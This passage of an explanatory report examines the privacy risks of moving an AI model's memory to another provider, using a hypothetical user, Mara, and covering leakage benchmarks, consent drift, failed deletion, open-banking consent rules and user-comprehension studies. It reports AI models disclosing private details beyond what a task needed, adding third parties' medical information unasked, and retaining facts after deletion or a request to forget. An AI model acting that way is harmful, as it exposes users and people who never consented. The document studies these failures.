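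The links between records mattered as much as their content. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that connected the records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. A shared store that files everything under one user identifier supplies such a link. Checking entries one at a time for sensitive words would miss this risk. MemJoin combined conversations with a single assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about combining memory from different applications.

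Giving the model just one record stopped the disclosures, but with the memory system A-Mem it also cut task completion from 20.1% to 13.2%. Filtering the finished answers worked better, stopping nearly all disclosures without reducing task completion. However, the filter used information about what each task permitted, which a real assistant would often have to guess.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity judges such disclosures by whether the information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, so labelling the diagnosis "sensitive" doesn't settle who should receive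 it.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory in a test for assistants with memory. The test uses ten invented people, each with an average of 147 attributes and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 judged which attributes each task required and which would be inappropriate to share, taking the viewpoints of three types of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the judgments on which all three agreed.

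Each model then wrote the messages with all of the person's memories in its context. The violation rate is the share of attributes that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, over all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that it included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
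| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These rates don't describe a single message. If a model reveals an attribute with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in five attempts is about 23%. GPT-5's violation rate was 9.6% after one attempt at each of 40 tasks and 25.1% after five. A typical message is therefore much safer than the table suggests, but the risk accumulates over the many messages someone sends in years of using an assistant.

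Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. In other messages in the study, models gave a divorce case number to a human resources department and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. Prompting models to be more cautious reduced unnecessary disclosures but also led them to omit necessary information.

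When researchers added more inappropriate attributes to the memory while keeping the number of necessary ones constant, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and its completeness stayed the same. Importing a user's entire memory could therefore give an assistant more to leak without making it better at the user's tasks.

Newer models seem to do better. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, ran CIMemories on 2026 models and found the lowest violation rate, 2.6%, with GPT-5.5. But the original labels weren't public, so they had GPT-5.5 produce new ones, and it was therefore graded against its own labels. Some of these are questionable. For instance, it labeled the fact that an employee had missed no work "since becoming sober" as necessary to share with a performance review committee. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points to another weakness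 of the benchmark, that many of its memories make sense only alongside others.

People disagree about these norms too, so an assistant can't satisfy everyone with one fixed rule. When Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to judge messages written by AI agents, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information.

Training can make a model better or worse at protecting privacy. The method in *It Takes Two* (2026) kept a small model's violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for harmless purposes can make a model worse at keeping memories private. The same imported file could therefore become more or less risky after a model update.

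### Mara's health, her sister and her employer

Contextual integrity separates three of Mara's entries that look alike in the store.

| Entry | Where the information came from | A use that fits | A use that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | Private questions about sleep and a racing heart | Advice to Mara about sleep | A message to one of her clients |
| Sister's divorce | A conversation in confidence | Helping Mara support her sister | A lasting profile of the sister |
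| Unreleased product | Work on a presentation | Work in an assistant her employer has approved | A personal account with another company |

Moving the health entry may suit Mara if she wants the new assistant to keep advising her about sleep. The harm would come from using the entry elsewhere and from presenting a guess as a diagnosis.

The case of Mara's sister is harder because Mara can't give permission on her behalf. Asking an assistant for advice about a relative in a single conversation may not be very different from asking a friend, but a stored entry lasts longer than the conversation, and the transfer gives a copy to a second company. The sister has no account with either company, so she can't see the entry, correct it or remove it from the export.

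Assistants also pass on information about people other than their users. In one of Tamber and colleagues' scenarios, the user asked for an email giving a logistics officer the family sizes and registration numbers of households that needed food rations. Claude Opus 4.7 added medical details about malnourished children and a breastfeeding mother. The researchers had selected scenarios in which models leak, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

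Jarin and colleagues found similar leaks from memory when Gemini sent emails. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including the names of family members and a mother's maiden name, although none of this information appeared in the current conversation. The test was a proof of concept that used prompts meant to draw out stored information.

A company's confidential information comes with expectations similar to those for a person's private information. Mara's employer told her about the product so that she could do her job. If her old assistant was on an approved work account and the new one is on a personal account, the transfer takes the information out of the employer's control, even if Mara only wanted to keep her writing preferences. If she asked the old assistant to leave out her employer's projects, she would still have to check the list, because the model might not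 classify "the March launch" as confidential.

### Training and advertising

The receiving company gets in one paste what its competitor took months or years to gather. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, observes that Google's demonstration of its import tool shows a log described in its own text as "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories. A system assembled this portrait from remarks the person had made in passing.

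Google is fairly clear that it uses chats imported from uploaded archives for AI training and human review, which could include everything Mara typed about her sister and the product. Removing information after training is difficult. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which Jarin and colleagues quote, acknowledges that erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

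It is less clear whether companies use imported memories for advertising. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicted in September that imports would have "a substantial impact for advertisers". This is a trade journalist's forecast and doesn't show that Google targets advertisements with imported memories. A limited search in December 2026 found no terms from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI specifically covering whether they may use imported memory for advertising. Mara should therefore check her new account's training settings and advertising policy before she imports anything, though both can change later.

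A company could profit from a user's stored memory without showing it to anyone. For example, it could place the user in a group of people who sleep badly and charge advertisers to reach that group. The entries that Dash and colleagues studied would suit this purpose because many of them recorded what users wanted. New America is particularly concerned that inferences about mood and stress give companies an incentive to exploit people's emotional states.

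### What users gain and what they can check

The case for moving memory is that an assistant can't adapt to circumstances it doesn't know about. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, express this as

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

S is the user's actual situation, H is everything the assistant has observed, and A is what it does. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The formula means that the assistant's actions can't reflect the user's situation more closely than its observations do. If Mara's new assistant doesn't know that she freelances, even a much better model won't remind her about invoices.

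This is only an upper limit, and extra information may not help with a particular task, as the CIMemories test showed. Talebirad and colleagues cite a several-week trial in which people who told a chatbot more about their circumstances got more relevant suggestions. They argue that users should decide what an assistant can observe and be able to extend or withdraw access based on how well it performs. Their own evidence is preliminary because it comes from one person who used a prototype for six months.

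Limiting what the assistant retrieves protects privacy but can remove the benefits of memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases in which a memory from one area of life could intrude on an unrelated question. The median failure rate was 53%, although the cases were deliberately difficult and a model failed a case if any of its three answers was bad. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 18%, but when a memory was needed, GPT-5.2 failed in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2%.

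The researchers also tried a filter that passed on only memories similar to the question. At its strictest setting, average intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. At that setting, Mara's assistant would stop bringing up her anxiety, but it would also ignore most of what she had imported. *BenchPreS* describes a similar trade-off, in which models that follow a user's preferences more closely also apply them more often in messages where they don't belong.

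Users can inspect and edit their entries, which gives them more control than they have over most advertising profiles. But the list they see may be incomplete. When Jarin and colleagues asked about attributes one by one, the assistants revealed more of them than the visible memory did, by an average of 21 percentage points. Gemini and Copilot showed no stored attributes after ordinary conversations, though Gemini has since added its summary page. Mara could therefore learn more than the list shows by asking her old assistant specific questions, such as what it remembers about her health or family.

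Deletion was also unreliable. The researchers deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT still disclosed the right information in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Clearing the old account after a transfer is sensible, but it may not remove everything.

Mara can also give an assistant less to remember. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites personal questions as general ones, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. In a small test of about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewritten messages revealed less about the user, and the answers remained broadly similar. This would help with Mara's future questions, but any archive she uploads would still contain her old ones.

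## How consent falls out of date after a transfer

When a user moves their memory to another agent or application, they agree to that one transfer. The memory and the companies that use it keep changing afterwards, while the agreement stays the same. Consent drift is the growing gap between what the user agreed to and what companies later do with the data.

The term "consent drift" has no established scholarly source. PathToProject's *Consent Drift in CDP Event Pipelines* (2024), a practitioner's article, applies it to marketing databases that lose track of customers' privacy choices as data moves between systems. NHI Management Group's *Consent drift*, a glossary entry on the security of automated accounts, uses it for an action that is still technically permitted although the original consent no longer clearly covers it, and notes that definitions vary between vendors. The same organisation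 uses "runtime consent drift" for a different problem, in which a website records a visitor's choice correctly but its scripts still send the data. The closest academic term is "representational drift", which *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) uses for the weakening link between someone's original consent and what a model produces after further training.

### Mara's memory over one year

Suppose Mara pastes her 40 entries into the new assistant in January. She also saves them in a shared memory store and lets a bookkeeping application read the entries about her work so it can prepare invoices.

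| Month | What changes | How her consent falls out of date |
|---|---|---|
| March | The bookkeeping application starts using the entries to offer her loans | A new purpose |
| May | A payroll company buys the application and gets access to the entries | A new recipient |
| August | The work category has grown from 12 entries to 45 | New entries under an old grant |
| September | The assistant infers from her questions about notice periods that she plans to resign | An inference she never saw |
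| November | Her sister's marriage has recovered, but the memory still describes a divorce | A fact that is no longer true |

The first three changes multiply each other:

possible uses = entries × recipients × purposes

In January, Mara approved 12 × 1 × 1 = 12 uses. By August there are 45 × 2 × 2 = 180, but she hasn't approved any more. The access token is still valid, so a technical check would pass.

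Memory is especially likely to be used for new purposes because its value comes from reuse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the link between collecting data and its stated purpose weakens as an agent's memory grows. New recipients can also appear within a single task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, but the booking fails. The agent then tries another restaurant, while the first still has the address.

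Changing a setting may not stop a system from making inferences about a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began addressing people, including people who had switched memory off, by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations.

An outdated fact is a different problem, because the company may be doing exactly what Mara agreed to. She wanted the assistant to help her support her sister, but advice based on a divorce that isn't happening won't do that. The entry may have had a time limit that consolidation removed. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction that is valid until 30 June. An agent stores the payment details without the date and sends money to an obsolete account on 13 July.

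### Withdrawing access and recalling a copy

Mara can stop the bookkeeping application from reading the shared store by revoking its token, but that doesn't erase what the application has already read. Other agents may also keep working with data they received from the application. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that an agent further down the chain may continue to act as if the consent were still in force.

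Mara can't withdraw a pasted copy by cutting a connection. The new assistant can keep using the entries without access to the old one, and the old company may not know where she took them. She has to remember which companies hold a copy and contact each one. However, a copy doesn't receive anything she tells the old assistant later. Continuing access is easier to end, but it can pass on more information until she ends it.

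The GDPR deals with both situations. Under Article 5, companies must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences. Using Mara's invoicing entries to sell her loans would be hard to justify under these factors without asking her again.

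Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. It also has no effect if the company relies on another legal ground, such as a contract, although the limits on the purposes for which it can use the data still apply. If Mara withdraws her consent and the company has no other ground for keeping the data, Article 17 requires it to erase the data "without undue delay".

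Under Article 19, the company must also tell every recipient of the data it disclosed that the data has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Mara can ask who the recipients are. Notification works best for direct transfers and shared stores, where the company knows who received the data. With a pasted summary, the old company gave the text to Mara herself, so it arguably has no recipient to notify. Her sister never consented, so she has no consent to withdraw. She could request erasure only if she knew the entry existed.

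### One deletion request

In December, Mara decides to remove everything about the divorce. She starts with the old assistant, where the information is in both a saved entry and the conversation it came from. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, showed why deleting only one isn't enough. A Copilot user deleted a fact from the saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, but Copilot used the fact again because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT let users delete whole conversations but not single messages. Gemini let them delete single messages, but its replies could still reveal what those messages had contained.

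Clearing the old assistant's memory doesn't affect the new assistant, which still has the pasted list, the entries it made from that list, and anything it has written since. Suppose the new assistant recorded in spring that Mara keeps alternate weekends free to look after her niece. That entry exists because of a divorce it doesn't mention. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile can remain active after the system has removed the interaction that supported it.

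Ohrimenko defines everything that a complete deletion of message *m* has to cover:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ ⋃ { Dep(m′) : m ∈ context(m′) }

Here context(m′) is the set of messages in the model's context when it wrote *m′*. The definition covers *m*, every reply written with *m* in context, every later reply written with any of those in context, and so on. This is deliberately strict, since a reply may have ignored *m*. If an assistant puts all its memories into every conversation, deleting one memory would mean deleting nearly every later reply.

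An import makes this worse. Mara pasted her 40 entries as one message, so every entry in the new assistant has that message as its source. Deleting the message and everything derived from it would remove the entry about the cello along with the one about the divorce. The new assistant could avoid this by storing each line of the import as a separate source when it arrives.

Deleting data from backups is harder, because companies often can't edit them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes storing memory in encrypted form and destroying the keys to a message and its derivatives on request, which leaves the backup copies unreadable. The method depends on a complete record of what the model had in its prompt, so it could miss entries derived through a tool that reads memory outside the system. It also doesn't affect data in the bookkeeping application or an email that the assistant has already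 sent.

Some safeguards that establish where an entry came from also make it harder to delete. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a permanent record that nobody can alter conflicts with a right to erasure. But a system with no record of derivation can't find the entry about the niece. A practical compromise would be to keep the links between entries but allow the system to delete their content.

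### Whether agents forget when asked

MemSecBench, published in July 2026, tests whether agents can repair their memory after an attack. Chen, Xie and colleagues wrote 310 cases set in 48 everyday and professional contexts. They ran each case on 24 configurations, which combined two agent programs, four memory systems and three models. In each case, the agent encountered hostile content during an ordinary task. If it stored the content, the researchers copied the resulting memory and used one copy to test whether the attack worked and the other to test repair.

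For the repair, the agent receives a general instruction to check its memory against authoritative documents, correct or delete only what is unsafe, and keep the rest, but the instruction doesn't identify the hostile entry. Averaged over the 24 configurations, agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of the cases in which they had stored it. They kept all the required harmless entries in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The agent therefore also lost something it should have kept in roughly a third of the successful removals.

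The results depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent program. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the success rate was 93.3% in the agent program OpenClaw and 24.0% in Hermes. A user therefore can't predict how well an assistant will repair its memory just by knowing which model it uses. The researchers ran each case once per configuration, and the model judging the results agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, so small differences mean little.

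Mara's request is more specific because she can say what she wants removed. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on six memory systems with up to three models in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* Their benchmark has 50 invented long-term conversations with 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation has a copy without the requests, so a system gets no credit for "forgetting" a fact it never stored.

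A request to forget a fact passed only if the system no longer revealed the fact, even when asked trick questions, and still remembered unrelated facts. In most cases, it also had to be able to learn a similar new fact. The best combination passed two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. This standard is much stricter than MemSecBench's. On direct questions alone, the memory systems treated the fact as forgotten in 7.1% to 40.6% of cases.

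Most failures happened because the request never changed the store. A basic retrieval system saves the request like any other message, so asking it to forget the divorce adds another message about the divorce. Other systems deleted too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, removed a user's street address that no request had mentioned. Replacing an old value with a new one seemed to work much better on the two stronger models, but trick questions often brought the old value back. If Mara tells the assistant "my sister is no longer divorcing," that may correct its answers without erasing the history.

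When a conversation is deleted, any summary of it needs to be handled separately. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in 50 conversation histories and then tried to delete them. When they deleted only the original text, the code was still recoverable from a summary in about 20% of cases, the same as with no deletion. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summary as well brought the rate to zero. The researchers tested only for exact codes, so they wouldn't have detected a paraphrase such as "Mara's sister is living alone now".

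Even a perfect deletion of every explicit statement can leave enough evidence to work out the fact. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, designed 456 secrets and spread clues to each across months of invented conversations. In one, a user wants the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Separate messages still mention the contract, the firm's owner and the couple's relationship. A deletion X succeeds only if

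D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

D is the set of messages that state the secret, and 𝒮 is the collection of all minimal sets of clues that reveal it. The deletion has to remove every message in D and at least one clue from each set in 𝒮. Deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average, but the systems had trouble finding them.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a model about each secret after the direct statement was gone. When the model searched the memory normally, it often failed to answer. When the researchers gave it all the surviving clues, it recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. After a clean-up removed ten more messages, chosen by a model, it recovered 39% to 76% with all the remaining clues and only 4% to 33% with normal search. An assistant that says it doesn't know may therefore still hold the answer, and a later assistant with better search could find it. The researchers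 planted several redundant clues for every secret, so these rates don't show how often ordinary memories contain such clues.

Facts are easier to remove on request if a system tracks from the start what it derives from them. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, gives the model at most five relevant messages for each reply and records which ones it used. In a test with 100 invented people, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered at least 96% of questions about facts that users had asked it to remove. DeLLM answered 2.5%, close to the rate for a model without memory, and it answered almost every question about the remaining facts. The test used two small models and short personal statements, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work on years of conversation.

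### Consent that expires in open banking

If deletion is unreliable, consent could at least end automatically when a user does nothing. Open banking has tried several versions of this.

EU rules that took effect in September 2019 required banks to verify a customer's identity with at least two factors before another firm first read the account. Banks could then waive the check for up to 90 days. Some did, while others repeated it more often, which made budgeting applications tedious to use. Since 25 July 2023, an amendment has extended the interval to 180 days and barred banks from repeating the check sooner unless they suspect fraud or unauthorised access. The check confirms the customer's identity without establishing whether they still want the application to have their data, although an application they have abandoned does lose access when they don't respond.

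The United Kingdom separated renewing consent from authenticating with the bank. In November 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, removed the need for customers to authenticate with their bank every 90 days. Instead, the firm that reads the data must ask the customer to reconfirm consent every 90 days and stop collecting data if they don't. A customer with accounts at four banks can reconfirm once in the application instead of logging in to each bank. The weakness is that the firm asking for consent benefits if the customer agrees.

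Australia limits an individual's consent to 12 months, after which the firm needs a new one, though some consents from businesses can last longer. The Australian rules also go further on data already collected, requiring the firm to delete or de-identify what it no longer needs. Both the bank and the receiving firm must provide a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw their consents. British banks and applications offer similar dashboards, and in June 2023 the European Commission proposed making them compulsory for EU banks.

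A longer interval between prompts means fewer of them but leaves unused access open for longer. If people abandon applications at random points in an interval of T days, access then stays open for an average of T/2 days. The table applies this to someone with ten connected applications and one prompt for each.

| Rule | Prompts per year | Average time that unused access stays open |
|---|---|---|
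| EU before July 2023, and the UK's reconfirmation (90 days) | About 41 | 45 days |
| EU since July 2023 (180 days) | About 20 | 90 days |
| Australia (12 months) | 10 | About 6 months |

These figures are calculated rather than observed. A limited search in December 2026 found no official or academic figure for how many customers open banking firms lose at renewal, or for how many permissions stay active after people stop using an application. Firms that depend on account access argued that the 90-day check made them lose customers, but they had a commercial interest in a longer interval. Even a reliable figure for lost customers would be ambiguous, because some people who don't renew no longer want the service, while others miss the message or give up on the login.

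### Expiry and repeated prompts

Frequent requests to renew consent can undermine it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* cites cookie banners, which taught people to click through without making an informed choice. Medical research has the same problem with dynamic consent, which lets participants change their choices over time. *Dynamic consent* describes a version in which these preferences travel with a participant's samples and data. But *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that asking participants about every new use can tire them and cause some to drop out, and that consent loses its validity once it becomes routine.

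One way to ask for consent less often is to ask when something changes instead of on a fixed date. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent protocol for software agents, requires new consent when a service changes its policy, when the agent's capabilities change, or when the agent starts acting for a different person. With similar triggers, Mara would have been asked about the loans in March and the payroll company in May. The triggers would have missed the gradual growth from 12 entries to 45, so a fixed date is still useful for catching slow changes.

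Expiry works well for a shared memory store, because the store can refuse an expired token just as a bank can. The store could also end access without a prompt when an application hasn't read anything for 90 days. The Australian deletion rule is more relevant to pasted memory, where there is no access to end. A receiving company could offer to delete imported entries that the assistant hasn't used for a year, though it would face the same problems with summaries and derived entries.

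Users renewing consent to share memory also need more information than bank customers do. A bank customer who renews access to transactions knows roughly what they are sharing, since next month's transactions will resemble last month's. But Mara's work category might now contain the name of a new client or a guess that she is about to resign. A useful renewal prompt would show her the 33 entries added since January, list inferences separately, and let her exclude individual entries.

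If a user ignores a consent prompt, the safest default is to suspend the application's access and keep the stored memory intact. Automatic deletion could remove an entry the user relies on, such as a drug allergy, because they were on holiday when the prompt arrived.

Event-based consent leaves open who decides whether a use is new. The biobank literature has the same unresolved question about how different a study must be before researchers have to ask for consent again. If the bookkeeping company decides, it has a financial reason to treat lending as part of bookkeeping.

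## What people understand when they approve a transfer

A new request for consent protects Mara only if she understands it. To make an informed choice, she needs to know what will move, who will receive it, what they will use it for, how long they can use it and how she can undo the transfer. The answers depend on the route the transfer takes.

| Question | Pasting 40 entries | Connecting an application to a shared store |
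|---|---|---|
| What moves? | The text she pastes | Entries in the permitted categories, including later ones |
| Who receives it? | The new assistant's company | The application, and any firm it passes entries to |
| For what purpose? | Answering her, and possibly training models | The purposes named in the grant |
| For how long? | Until the company deletes it | Until the token expires or she revokes it, though copies may last longer |
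| How can she undo it? | Delete the entries, the pasted message and anything derived from them | Revoke the token and ask the application to delete what it has read |

Approving a transfer doesn't show that a user understands it. Nor does trust, because she can trust a company without knowing what data it receives, and satisfaction may only mean that the process was quick. Yet in open banking, customers' consent is the main legal basis on which other firms process their data, as Whitley and Pujadas (2018) noted in a study for the UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel.

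### Understanding, ease and reassurance

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people share bank data and some other records with firms they choose. According to the Australian Treasury (2023), their consent must be voluntary, express, informed, specific as to purpose, time limited and easily withdrawn. The Data Standards Body, which develops the scheme's standards, tests comprehension by asking participants to recall the terms of their consent, both immediately after giving it and later. This is a better test than asking whether they felt informed, because their answers can be checked against the actual terms.

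In 2022, the Data Standards Body studied whether it could simplify the consent process. The 290 participants took part in interviews, surveys and trials of prototype screens, and the researchers measured engagement, comprehension and sentiment separately. Measuring them separately matters because the government wanted a simpler process, and people could like a shorter screen but learn less from it. Consumer Data Standards' *Phase 2 CX report* describes an earlier round of tests with only 31 participants. That sample skewed toward younger people and early adopters, who may find such screens easier than most people do.

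The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which set up the UK's open banking system, drew on 18 months of customer research for its *Themes Identified from Consumer & SME Research* (2022). Its researchers found that customers felt reassured when they understood each step, and that many found phone apps easier than websites, partly because apps show less information on the screen. Ease and reassurance were sensible goals for the Entity, which wanted people to adopt open banking, but a screen can be easy because it leaves out something the customer needs to know.

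The Entity's *Payments Journeys Research* (2018) also tested how well people understood payments. In a ten-minute online survey, 1,500 consumers and 500 small businesses each went through two payment processes. A payment is simpler than a memory transfer because the customer can check one amount and one recipient. Mara has 40 entries to check, and some of their consequences may appear only months later.

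### Who has access and for how long

The largest surveys on this subject come from The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by banks. Banks compete with some financial apps and hold the data those apps need, so they benefit if customers become wary of sharing it. For The Clearing House's *2021 Consumer Survey*, the research firm Hall & Partners surveyed 4,019 US bank customers online in September 2021, about half of whom used financial apps.

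Only 23% of these users knew that an app could keep reading their data until they revoked its access or changed their bank login. Another 37% thought that access ended when they closed or deleted the app. When asked "How do you think fintech apps use your data", 59% answered that the apps used it for purposes the user had specifically consented to. Yet on average 77% of an app's users hadn't read all its terms, so many who gave this answer hadn't read everything they had agreed to.

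Some of the survey's other figures are less reliable. The question "Are you aware that apps may use third parties to access your banking information?" reveals the fact it asks about, so it measures what people say they already knew. The Clearing House also reported that 78% of users "didn't know" that data aggregators, the companies that collect bank data for apps, regularly access data even after the user closes or deletes the app. But the accompanying chart shows that 22% were "extremely aware" of this, so the 78% seems to include people who were somewhat aware.

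During the survey, respondents learned several facts about how apps operate, including that apps may accept no responsibility for a security breach. The share confident that their data was private fell from 73% to 50%, and only 40% said they were less likely to keep using the apps. The drop in confidence shows that selected facts can reduce trust, but the survey didn't test whether respondents could then say who held their data.

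Earlier Clearing House surveys found a similar gap between concern and behaviour. According to the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication, two thirds of app users in the 2018 survey were extremely or very concerned about data privacy, but only 22% would give up an app to avoid sharing their login details. Banking Dive reported that four in five users in the 2019 survey of nearly 4,000 people weren't fully aware that apps or other companies may store their bank login. An access token lets an app connect without storing the login, but it can remain valid after the user has forgotten granting it.

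Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared what people remembered about granting app access with their actual permissions. They first asked 432 Google users whether they had ever given another company's app access to their account. In a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps from their account settings. Of the 95 returning participants who had answered "no" or "unsure", 52 had connected at least one app.

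The researchers then showed each of the 143 participants who had connected apps up to three of those apps. A third of these participants couldn't recall authorising at least one, and 49% hadn't known that at least one could access parts of their Google account. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access. About two thirds of the sample were under 35, and the study predates the current generation of AI agents. But the same problem would affect a shared memory store, where permission also continues after the user stops thinking about it.

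Some participants trusted an app because it worked with Google. One thought, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." Mara could make the same mistake if a bookkeeping application appeared on her assistant's list of connections. She might assume the assistant's company had vetted how the application uses memory, when it may have checked only that the connection worked.

### Reading an export

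People who receive all their data may still not learn what they want to know. In *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access* (Borem, Pan and colleagues, 2024), 33 people requested their own data from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. They wrote down questions they hoped to answer, explored the files in a purpose-built viewer and marked anything confusing, creepy, interesting or surprising. Afterwards, they said whether they had found answers.

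| Subject of the question | Questions asked | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Location records | 13 | 11 |
| How or how long the company stores data | 12 | 10 |
| The company's business practices | 15 | 5 |
| How the company views the user | 3 | 1 |
| Totals, such as hours spent on the service | 8 | 0 |

Participants could usually find out whether a particular kind of record existed. They did much worse with questions that required a calculation or an explanation of what the company did with the data. Participants judged for themselves whether a question was "fully answered". One Google user concluded that the company keeps data "forever", while another found that signed-in data expires after 26 months. They may have been looking at different records, but the study didn't mark such answers as right or wrong.

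Some participants found data they thought they had deleted, and many wanted to erase part of what they saw. But even with the special viewer, confusion accounted for about 30% of the marks on Facebook exports and nearly 60% on Amazon exports. An assistant's memory list is much easier to read than these files, but it is difficult to understand because each sentence leaves information out.

People often ask for the missing details. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, cites a study in which 82% of users wanted to see data the company had derived about them, but only 39% of responses to data access requests included any. For metadata (information about the records themselves), the figures were 73% and 4%. Mara would need both kinds of information to learn that the anxiety disorder is an inference and that the invoice address came from a web page.

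In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), nearly 72% of 400 participants said they already knew they could request their data, but far fewer had done so. The 72% may be too high for the general public. A fifth of the participants said they had requested data for a research study, which suggests that the sample included many experienced survey takers. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, June 2026) still lists poor usability among the main obstacles to moving data. Dusseault works for the Data Transfer Initiative, which campaigns for such transfers.

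### Beliefs about assistant memory

Many people don't know that an assistant has a memory to move. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 users were entirely unaware that the assistant used memory, and 30 hadn't noticed when it added something. Memory has become much more prominent since then, so these numbers are probably out of date.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, and found several incompatible explanations of how memory works. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation. Others believed their chats went directly into the model's training data. A third group described something closer to the real process, in which the assistant selects and summarises information. Many admitted they didn't know, and one participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

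Mistaken beliefs about what an assistant remembers could lead to different errors during a transfer. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation may not expect an old remark to appear in an export. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that some users made the opposite mistake and asked a model to continue work from an earlier session that it couldn't access. Someone who expects that kind of access might also assume that the new assistant has the context behind an imported entry, when it has received only a sentence.

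Users are also likely to misjudge where entries come from. In early 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page that they controlled what ChatGPT remembers and could teach it something by saying so. But in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command, close to the share Dash and colleagues found. If Mara believes the list contains only what she taught the assistant, she has less reason to suspect an unfamiliar line.

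Deletion confuses users even more. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 15 regular AI users to manage information they didn't want an assistant to remember. Only three found the memory controls by themselves. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget or stop retaining the information, and two deleted the conversation. Asking is understandable because it works with a person, but Ohrimenko showed that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact doesn't remove it.

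Several participants didn't trust that deletion had worked. One deleted both the conversation and the memory entries to "cover my bases" and still wasn't sure. Another asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then tested whether it could recall it. The assistant said it couldn't, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." A user of an AI companion quoted in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) was sure that the provider keeps its own copy. These doubts are often justified, but a sceptical user may not know which copy remains or how to remove it.

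### Forty lines on a screen

Mara's import screen shows her the text of every entry, but recognising a risky one depends on what she already knows. The wording won't help her much, because one of the memory prompts that Zhan and colleagues tested includes an instruction to preserve exact values, which can make a false address look as precise as a real one.

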